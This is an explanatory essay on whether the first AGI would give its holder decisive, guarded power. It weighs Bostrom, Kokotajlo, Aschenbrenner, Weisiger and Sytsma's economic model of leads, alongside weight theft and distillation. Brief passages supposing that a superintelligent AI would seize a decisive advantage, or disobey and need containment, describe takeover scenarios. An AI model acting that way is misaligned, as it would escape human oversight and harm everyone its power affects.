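# Would the first AGI concentrate power, and could its developer keep it secure?

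## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Many writers on AI policy expect that whoever builds the first one will guard it closely and gain power that no rival can match. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe a version of this belief in which the first state with AGI would enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" over its rivals. They warn that an all-out race for that advantage would itself endanger the United States.

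The claim has five steps, and each can fail separately:

1. Someone reaches AGI first.
2. AGI gives that developer a large advantage.
3. The holder guards the system instead of sharing it or selling it freely.
4. The protection holds long enough for the holder to use the advantage.
5. The advantage turns into power that others cannot check.

The claim could fail at each point. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that AGI might emerge without a distinct or observable moment of arrival, in which case nobody could say with confidence who built it first. A system that matched people at most tasks but cost more than their wages would give its owner little advantage. A company might earn more by selling access to its system than by keeping it to itself. A foreign intelligence service might copy the system within a month. Even a state with sole possession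 of AGI would gain wealth or influence only if it applied the system to valuable tasks and did them more cheaply than it could by other means.

Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The steps also depend on one another. How long the protection must hold depends on how fast the advantage grows, and a holder who sells access gives rivals something to learn from. The worry can remain even if a step fails. For example, a developer that sold AGI to everyone could still have great power if it could cut customers off at will.

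Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks down a related argument, that the United States should race to build AI that would let it dominate its rivals. The argument combines several claims: that such AI is possible, that American dominance would be good, that the country could build the system soon enough to justify the expense, and that racing is still the best option once rivals react. People usually debate the last claim and treat the others as background.

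### Where the bar for AGI lies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of economic competition over AGI, cites two common definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The economists Korinek and Suh use a stricter definition: an AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists definitions based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. A profit test fits awkwardly with the idea of a guarded system, because the developer would probably have to sell access widely to earn that much.

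The choice of definition can affect policy. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes.

Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Some of the strongest claims about power concern superintelligence, and they apply to the first AGI only if it quickly leads to superintelligence.

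### Why a model is cheap to copy

A present-day AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. Training sets the weights, which start as random values. The developer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Chips repeat this across trillions of words. In later stages, the developer rewards the model for useful answers and solved problems, which changes the weights further.

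Running the model is separate from training it. The weights stay fixed while the chips combine them with the user's request and produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Training a leading model takes months in large data centres and follows a long period of research and failed experiments. Together, these can cost billions of dollars. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Much of that money will pay for running models for customers, so these totals show the scale of the industry but cannot be used to estimate the price of any one model.

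All this spending produces a file. If a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second would carry it out of the building in a little over two hours. Because the copy is exact, a spy who steals the weights has the finished model, unlike one who steals the design of a nuclear weapon and still has to find the uranium or plutonium.

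The thief still needs hardware to run the model. The weights must be held in the memory of specialised chips, and a chip with 288 gigabytes of memory would hold a little over a quarter of the file in this example. One working copy would take at least four such chips, and more in practice, because the chips also need memory for the calculations they do as the model runs. A state could easily get that many. But much of the power that people expect from AGI comes from running very many copies at once, as a workforce or a research staff, and that takes data centres and electricity. Sytsma therefore distinguishes technology quality, which is how effective the AI is, from deployment, which is how far an economy has turned it into productive labour. A thief who steals the weights gets the technology quality but still has to build the capacity to deploy it.

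A developer that wants to guard a model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, none of which customers could download. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

### How rivals catch up without the file

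Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. Examples include a more efficient way to arrange the network and a training recipe that avoids a common failure. Many fit in a few pages or in an engineer's memory, so staff who change jobs can take them along. Rivals can also discover them independently, which security cannot prevent.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, even though the rival never has access to the weights. A company that sells access to the public will struggle to stop this entirely, because a distiller's questions can look like a customer's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it strengthened its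 protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could instead make a lead larger. If these systems replaced people as the main source of progress, each generation could build a stronger successor, a loop that many writers call recursive self-improvement. Mateusz cautions that nobody yet knows what conditions the loop requires or what its limits are. OpenAI regards the early stages as close enough to monitor. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

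### Leads and decisive advantages

The leading developer is the company or state project with the most capable AI system at a given time. Its lead can be measured in time or in capability. The lead in time is how long the next developer needs to match the leader's current capability. The lead in capability is the difference between what the two developers' systems can do on the same day.

A lead in capability can be converted into a lead in time if capability is measured on a single scale. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two points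 are worth about seven weeks. This small lead may not be real, because Epoch's 90% confidence interval for an earlier OpenAI model, o3, is about three points wide. On the software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability. If automated AI research made the field move five times as fast, a seven-week lead would equal ten points instead of two. A follower could stay seven weeks behind and still face a widening gap in ability for as long as the pace kept rising. This matters for the claim because security gives the holder time, and the holder's power depends on what it can do with that time.

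In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects that is sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz stresses how demanding this standard is. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get its way in any of those wars. A developer's home country might gain something short of domination, such as the ability to win a major war with heavy losses, or a stronger position in negotiations.

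Advocates of a race tend to use looser terms. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, writes of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems unjustified, since a country can have clear military superiority over a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to dictate to it.

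Sytsma introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for a process in which feedback among AI capability, deployment and investment makes an initial lead grow, until the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful length of time. An ordinary first-mover advantage is an early lead that lasts for a limited period. A companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, stresses that the gap has to be growing. A modest lead can therefore qualify when a large but shrinking one does not.

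The economic and strategic advantages can occur together or separately. Sytsma allows that an economic gap could result from world-dominating technology or build up from modest beginnings. His model covers income but not military power, and he distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so.

### Who the holder might be

A company that built AGI would own the weights and decide who could use them, but it would operate inside a state with courts, police and an army. A government could hold AGI by building it, taking over a company's project, or compelling the company to work for it. Sytsma and CNAS both write mainly about the state level, with rival economies or states as the actors. A few individuals inside a company or government, such as executives or officials, could also hold AGI by controlling the systems' instructions, regardless of who legally owns them. These categories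 can overlap. For example, Mateusz mentions a small "ruling class" made up of the US government and its allied developers.

Power concentration here means a very small group gaining control over a country or the world without effective checks. The possible checks depend on who holds the power. Competitors and the state can restrain a company. Other states can restrain a government from outside, and courts, legislatures and voters can restrain it from within. The first checks on a few individuals are their own colleagues and institutions. A state could leave every rival behind while its own institutions kept working normally, and a small group could seize control of a country that was only slightly ahead of its rivals.

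### The leading developers in November 2026

Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, share the lead at the end of November 2026, with Google close behind. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Parekh reports that the two leading companies are level on Epoch's index, at about 174. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks but judge it poor at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its staff. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Parekh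 notes that OpenAI has an internal model that predicts text better than its public ones, by the company's own measure.

### Evidence for each step

The evidence varies in quality. Release records, test scores and security incidents are direct observations, but of systems that fall short of AGI. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 is a real case of one state alone having a revolutionary technology, though it is a single case and the technology was very different. Economic models can show which assumptions make a lead grow, but not whether those assumptions are true. Expert estimates and strategic analysis can address what nobody can yet observe, but they rely on judgement.

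| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Someone reaches AGI first | Test scores over time, which show how far apart the leading developers are and how quickly followers catch up |
| AGI gives a large advantage | Conceptual arguments about automated AI research; economic models of whether a lead grows or fades |
| The holder guards it | What AI companies release, sell and withhold; American nuclear secrecy |
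| The protection holds long enough | Security engineering and past thefts; the record of imitation and distillation; Soviet nuclear espionage |
| The advantage becomes power that others cannot check | What the United States could and could not do with its nuclear monopoly; expert estimates; analysis of how rival states would respond |

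## Why the first AGI might be decisive and closely guarded

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that one project could dominate the world by building advanced AI first. His argument starts with the speed of the takeoff, his term for the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, a project only a few weeks ahead could reach superintelligence before its nearest rival had begun its own takeoff.

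### From a fast takeoff to a single dominant project

Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, sets out Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to rise once machines reach human level, because success attracts money and researchers. At some point, which he calls crossover, the system contributes most of that effort itself, and recursive self-improvement begins.

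Whether this leads to an explosion depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that after crossover the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could well be low, because a project could buy far more hardware, the system could quickly read everything people have written, and finding a single missing insight could make years of earlier work suddenly useful. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

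Grace does not think the argument holds. One objection in the discussion of her notes is that a developer would use up the easy sources of improvement on the way to human level, leaving few for later. Events since then have supported this objection, as developers already train their models on trillions of words and spend enormous sums on chips, although none of the models yet counts as AGI.

Grace also doubts that crossover is near. She imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. A project reaches crossover only when its own products do a large share of its work. This argument looks weaker than in 2014, because AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments.

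Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff could leave one project dominant, as Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In the historical technology races he examines, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead. A six-month lead would let a project complete a two-week takeoff to superintelligence before its rival's takeoff began, but would matter little if takeoff lasted 30 years. In a takeoff of intermediate length, a second project might start its takeoff before the first had finished and still be far behind at the critical moment, because the leader would be improving much faster by then.

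A large enough gap would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body that can solve all major global coordination problems. But the leader might not use the advantage. A government, for example, might refuse a gamble that offered even odds of hegemony and destruction. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to use it.

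Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's notes, thinks this outcome would be very unusual for a new technology. A small group with a technical lead normally does less research than the rest of the world combined, so the world catches up. The group also tends to sell or lease its technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

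That estimate dates from when AI projects were small. Multiplying a billion dollars by 10,000 gives $10 trillion. A company that already spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same total. But its competitors have grown too, so it would still have to get far ahead of several projects of similar size.

### How a slower takeoff could still produce a winner

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued on LessWrong, an online forum, that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even without a sudden jump. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he restated the argument and corrected a major error in it.

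Kokotajlo assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a country with a 30-year lead in technology during the industrial era could have conquered the others. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so a leading AI project might well have one.

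The project would hoard its discoveries to keep its lead. It could use its own private ideas and everything others published, while each rival could use only the published ideas and its own. The project could therefore have more ideas than any single rival, even if the rest of the world discovered more in total. Those extra ideas would help it find new ones faster.

History seems to count against a developer keeping AGI to itself, since no country kept its technology to itself during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving, but entrepreneurs and spies took the designs abroad. Kokotajlo answers that the thieves had decades to steal from a whole economy. An AI company is a smaller target, and it might need to keep its secrets for only a few years or months.

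Commenters on the original essay replied that a project that refused to sell its technology would run short of money. Companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund further research. Without that income, a project has less to spend on chips and other people's technology. Kokotajlo pointed out that investors had supported unprofitable AI companies for years. But if AI made the economy grow very quickly, investors who stayed with such a project would soon be poor compared with those who backed its competitors. A government could avoid this by taxing the growing economy to pay for its project. A company could also sell the results and keep the method secret, as search engines do.

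Kokotajlo's own correction weakens his argument more than the commenters' objection does. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 120 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival learns ten a month, the rival is a year behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival learns 100 ideas a month, and the same 120 ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,200 ideas that the rival lacks.

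How a project's lead changes as progress accelerates depends on the source of the acceleration. Kokotajlo compares projects that rely only on their own discoveries to identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if the same strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

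Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely AI progress is spread among projects. He still thought one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably be enough, though he gave no calculation for that figure. Christiano agrees with him that a major power could pull ahead and become able to win a war easily, and that this could happen more quickly as progress accelerates.

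### What a four-month lead is worth

A developer's lead can grow in capability without growing in time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two developers progress at the same ordinary pace, and the leader is four months ahead. In month 0 the leader automates its research, which then runs five times as fast. The rival continues at the ordinary pace until month 4, when it reaches the level the leader had in month 0 and automates its own research. The table measures capability in months of ordinary progress, counted from that level.

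| Calendar month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Gap in capability | Lag in calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 months |
| 2 | 10 | −2 | 12 | 4 months |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4 months |
| 8 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 4 months |

By month 4 the leader has made 20 months of ordinary progress, and the gap has grown fivefold. Then the rival gets the same speed-up and the gap stops growing, though the rival still reaches each level four months after the leader.

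The leader therefore has each new ability to itself for four months. Faster research gives it more abilities, and stronger ones, but no extra time to use each one before the rival has it too. The gap matters only if the leader can do something important in those months that the rival can't undo after catching up. A cyberattack could be that quick, but building a fleet of submarines would take longer.

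The extra progress must also lead to abilities that matter outside the laboratory. Twenty months of ordinary progress might produce a system that can design new weapons, or one that mainly scores better on tests. The gap also matters less where defence is easier than attack, because the weaker side may be able to protect itself with a less capable system.

The fivefold speed-up is itself a demanding assumption. Grace cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that faster thinking would not speed up progress much because slower processes would soon hold it back. AI research needs experiments, which need chips, and some take weeks however quickly a researcher plans them. If AI cannot speed up a fifth of the work, even infinitely fast thinking would make the whole process only five times as fast. If AI does the other four-fifths ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 3.6, and the gap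 in the example peaks at about 14 months instead of 20. Discoveries might also become harder as the easy ones run out, which would slow both developers.

Theft changes the example more than any of this. Suppose the rival steals the leader's automated research system after one month, when the leader's capability is 5. The rival has less hardware, so its research runs at only 2.5 times the ordinary pace. Starting from 5, it reaches 12.5 by month 4, while the leader reaches 20. The theft cuts the gap from 20 months of progress to 7.5. If the rival had as much hardware as the leader, there would be no gap.

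### Aschenbrenner's case for military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the most detailed public case that such a gap would decide a war. He expects superintelligence to provide the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each more able than the best human. They could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade, and robots would then build their designs.

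Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

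He infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. The arithmetic works if progress is ten times as fast as normal, since two to three years would then equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress. He also says that a lead of only months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly. But for four months to equal 20 years of normal progress, research would have to run 60 times as fast as normal, and the armed forces would have to get the results in time to use them.

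The argument that the first AGI would be decisive also looks stronger when the assumed opponent is weak. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI would bring real military advantages but that people tend to overestimate them. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for Perry World House, the university's centre for global affairs, he accepts that an army unprepared for modern war should not fight a leading military power, and he thinks AI would make such a mismatch worse. He expects much smaller gains against an advanced military that simply lacks AGI.

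Weisiger's reasoning rests partly on the limits of intelligence in a contest, where an opponent who expects a clever enemy can act unpredictably, so that no plan works every time. Germany defeated France in 1940 by misleading the Allies about where its main attack would come. If the Allies had realised sooner and sent their forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

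### Routes from capability to power

Aschenbrenner names several ways superintelligence could defeat a rival. They need different amounts of time and equipment, so some are more feasible than others with a short lead.

**Disarming cyberattack.** Superhuman hacking is the route that best suits a lead of months, because it needs little new hardware. Aschenbrenner suggests that it could shut down the military of a country that lacks superintelligence. Weisiger agrees that AGI would be most likely to outperform people in cyber conflict, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because states air-gap their critical systems, keeping them off outside networks. He also notes that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not disabled the country.

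Air gaps can fail. Aschenbrenner's list of past intelligence operations includes one that got into an isolated nuclear weapons programme. But disarming a nuclear power would be much harder than damaging one programme, because the attacker would have to get into many isolated systems and disable them all at about the same time, without being able to test the complete plan. The Ukrainian evidence is also limited, since it shows only what human hackers achieved with the tools they had, and a superintelligent system might be able to do more.

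**Locating and destroying nuclear forces.** A state with nuclear weapons can inflict terrible losses on an attacker even while losing the war. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could take this ability away. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and robot-run factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

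The attack would need to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and on average two survive. Raising the success rate to 99.9% still leaves about an 18% chance that at least one survives. Missile defence could stop some of the surviving weapons, but the attacker would have to trust a system that nobody had used in a nuclear war. If all the attacks relied on the same method, one mistake could leave many weapons intact.

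Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting such a strike. He assumes that hiding nuclear weapons remains easier than finding them, and that launching them remains easier than stopping them. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would reverse both conditions, so Weisiger's assumption does not refute him. Weisiger's stronger point is that a single successful retaliation could do more harm than the victory was worth. A leader would need great confidence in the new technology before taking that risk, and a few months is a short time to gain it.

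**Faster weapons research.** AGI could design better drones, missiles and defences much faster than human engineers. The armed forces would still have to test the weapons, build them in large numbers and learn to use them. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides responded to drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so a military would have to keep replacing its losses, and the speed of its factories would limit how much it gained from its AI.

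Aschenbrenner answers that AI would run the factories too. He thinks economies could grow by tens of percent a year once robots replace human workers. Even growth that fast would take years to decide a war. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes about 9% larger in four months and more than twice as large in three years. A leader that relied on industrial output would need a lead of years and would have to protect its technology throughout.

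**Persuasion and political control.** A sufficiently persuasive AI might turn a rival's citizens or soldiers against their own government without a battle. Weisiger accepts that AI propaganda could confuse people and make them distrust even honest messages, but he does not believe that any message, however well worded, could make them act against their core interests. People who suspected a foreign AI was behind the messages might resist more strongly, which would also make conquered territory harder to govern.

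Weisiger and Aschenbrenner are partly discussing different systems. Weisiger mostly considers an AGI that makes better and faster decisions in warfare as it exists now, while Aschenbrenner describes a superintelligence that invents new kinds of weapon. Weisiger's objections are strong against the idea that the first AGI would bring dominance by itself, but weaker against a system that has gone through a long takeoff while its rivals made no progress. That scenario depends on the lead lasting long enough.

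### Slow adoption and the missing finish line

Other critics accept that AI will be powerful but doubt that being first matters much. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't have power outlets until many years later. No single inventor or company captured the benefits. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford became the most prominent early leader in cars because of its better production methods.

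Some of the essay's claims about the technology have also quickly become outdated. It says that the leading models of 2025 have many of the same weaknesses as those of 2022, and that superintelligence is probably not imminent. The historical argument does not depend on either claim, because even a much better model has to fit into hospitals, factories and armies that have their own equipment, rules and habits.

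Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate AI races between the United States and China, including the race to innovate and races to use AI well in the economy and in national security organisations. A country could win the race to innovate and lose the rest. In *The AI Trilemma*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby likewise stresses the difficulty of getting a model into use in an army, a government or a company, so a country does not win just by having the best model in a laboratory.

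This objection is weaker when the developer uses the model itself. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or armies to adapt. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to stop the capability gap from growing. It mainly limits how quickly the developer can turn that capability into wealth and military strength.

A related doubt is whether AGI is a point that anyone can reach first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises, say that AGI is not a clear threshold that people can act on. They expect AI's large effects to come from its gradual spread rather than from a sudden breakthrough. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) calls AGI an arbitrary term and welcomes its absence from the White House's AI Action Plan.

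If there is no threshold at which AGI begins, no developer can win simply by crossing it, but a lead can still grow. In the four-month example, the leader's research could speed up gradually, from one and a half times the ordinary pace to twice and then five times. The rival would go through the same stages four months later, and the gap in capability would grow along the way because research was accelerating.

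### Why the holder might guard its system

A developer that believed the first AGI would give it a decisive advantage would have an obvious reason to keep the system from rivals. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before rapid self-improvement begins, because China could use the stolen system to start the same process even if its own AI had been far behind. In 2024, however, he thought protecting algorithmic secrets was arguably even more important for the time being than protecting model weights. He estimated that the secrets would be worth at least as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger.

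Misuse is another reason for secrecy. A developer that runs the model itself can refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with the weights can get around those protections. Aschenbrenner fears that North Korea or a terrorist group could use a stolen superintelligence to design biological weapons. Secure systems would also help the developer contain its own AI if the AI tried to disobey instructions.

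Guarding a lead could also give a developer time for safety work. Aschenbrenner imagines a developer pausing for six months to check that its systems are safe. With a two-year lead, it could do that and remain ahead. With the four-month lead in the example, the rival would overtake it before the pause ended, unless the rival paused as well.

The developer might also have legal reasons not to publish the weights. If its model helped someone cause serious harm, the victims might sue. A company that sells access can withdraw a dangerous feature or close a customer's account, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

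### Why the holder might sell or share it

The strongest reason for a developer to share its best system is money. As Christiano argues, a technology becomes more useful as more people use it, and leading developers need revenue to pay for computing power. Investors who have put in billions of dollars will want a return, so a company that kept its best system entirely to itself would have to persuade them that waiting would earn more than selling, or find a government willing to fund it.

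Secrecy also removes outside checks. Researchers and customers who use a model find faults that its developer has missed. If only a few insiders can use it, those faults may remain until the system is doing something important. Weisiger expects an early military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, and a developer that refused outside testing would be more likely to leave them in place. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether the insiders were misusing the system.

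Strict security makes it harder to recruit and keep staff, because many researchers want to publish their work and discuss it with colleagues elsewhere. Aschenbrenner writes that most physicists rejected Leo Szilard's appeals for secrecy about nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, but accepted secrecy later, when the military danger became clearer. He proposes that AI companies adopt measures including intensive vetting, constant monitoring and limits on employees' freedom to leave. As evidence that secrecy can work, he notes that some trading firms manage to keep their secrets even though an employee could ruin the company's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

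Security measures also slow research. Aschenbrenner considers a set of measures that would reduce a laboratory's pace by 10%, and he thinks the slowdown is clearly worthwhile for a country trying to protect its lead. In the example of the two developers, a leader working at 90% of its rival's pace would take 40 months to lose a four-month lead, while a successful theft could remove it at once. A single company has less reason to accept the slowdown, because a domestic competitor that skipped the precautions could overtake it, and a theft from that competitor could give away many of the same secrets.

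A developer can sell some of what its AGI offers and keep the rest to itself. It can keep the weights on its own servers and charge for answers, though customers may then use those answers for distillation. It could also sell a general model to the public while keeping its best automated researcher for internal use, which would bring in revenue without directly giving rivals the system that makes its lead grow. Grace expects circumstances to make either selling or hoarding clearly better, and she gives the example of a lone inventor of writing. Writing would have made the inventor much more capable, but keeping it secret would have been a poor way to seize power, because writing is most useful when other people can read it.

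How closely AGI is guarded could depend as much on governments' beliefs as on companies' preferences. Weisiger expects only limited pressure for secrecy if policymakers accept that the advantage of being first is modest. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to conclude that the advantage is large as superintelligence approaches, and to impose strict security on companies that would not have chosen it.

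## Economic models of whether a lead grows or fades

Technological leads have usually faded, as Britain's did in industrial machinery and America's in semiconductors. Sytsma uses a mathematical model of two competing economies to work out what would have to be different for a lead in AGI to grow instead.

### Two economies and the gaps between them

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or groups of countries. Each produces goods with capital, human workers and AI. Sytsma assumes AI can do any job a person can, so an economy can keep adding AI labour without running short of people.

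The model follows the leader's advantage in four things:

- technology (Δx): how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI
- deployment (Δz): how much AI labour the economy uses
- hardware (Δh): how much AI the economy's chips, data centres and power supply can run
- capital (Δκ): how much other equipment and property there is per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the two economies are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has about 100 times as much. The gap in income per person (Δy) combines them:

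Δy = 0.3 Δκ + 0.7 (Δx + Δz)

The 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the capital and income gaps both soon equal Δx + Δz. If they respond slowly, the capital gap takes years to reach that size.

Seven numbers control how the gaps change.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
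| λz | How quickly the follower closes the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How quickly the follower closes the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

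A λ of −0.15 halves a gap in a little under five years if nothing else affects it. Once the leader's head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in technology gap = λx Δx + β Δz
- Change in deployment gap = λz Δz + ρ Δx − τ (Δz − Δh)
- Change in hardware gap = λh Δh + μ Δy

The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The leader then wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, so Δh replaces Δz in the technology and income equations. Hardware is "scarce" in this case and "ample" otherwise.

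### Three ways for a lead to grow

The simplest way for the lead to grow is for λx to be positive. The leader's better AI then speeds up its research by more than the follower gains from copying, and the technology gap grows by itself. In Sytsma's terms, this is the intelligence explosion. When the other parameters are within the ranges he tests, a positive λx always makes the lead grow.

A lead can also grow through deployment when λx is negative. Suppose hardware is ample and the leader is ahead in deployment. The extra experience improves its technology until the follower's catching up balances the gain, at a technology gap of β ÷ |λx| for each unit of the deployment gap. That better technology then widens deployment by ρ times as much. The lead grows if this gain is larger than what the follower recovers in deployment each year, which gives the condition:

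βρ > λx λz

Both λs are negative here, so their product is positive. It measures how strongly catching up works against the loop.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through investment. A lead in hardware lets the leader run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income, and some of the income pays for more hardware. The condition becomes:

βμ > λx (λh + μ)

The μ on the right appears because a hardware lead also raises income directly, which partly offsets the follower's catch-up in hardware. Scarce hardware can therefore protect a lead, because the richer economy can afford to build more of it.

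In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, the lead grows if hardware is ample and fades if it is scarce. He sets all three λs to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. The lead grows with ample hardware because βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225), and fades with scarce hardware because βμ (0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015). The study's mathematical appendix gives two further conditions for a lead to fade when hardware is scarce, and this case meets both, since λx + λh + μ is negative (−0.25) and τ is larger than λz.

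In these equations, the deployment gap would grow by about 14% a year if hardware were ample, but the hardware gap would settle at only about 30% of its size. The leader would therefore run short of hardware, and its lead would start to fade. The lead would halve only about every 32 years, so the gap would still look stable after 20 years.

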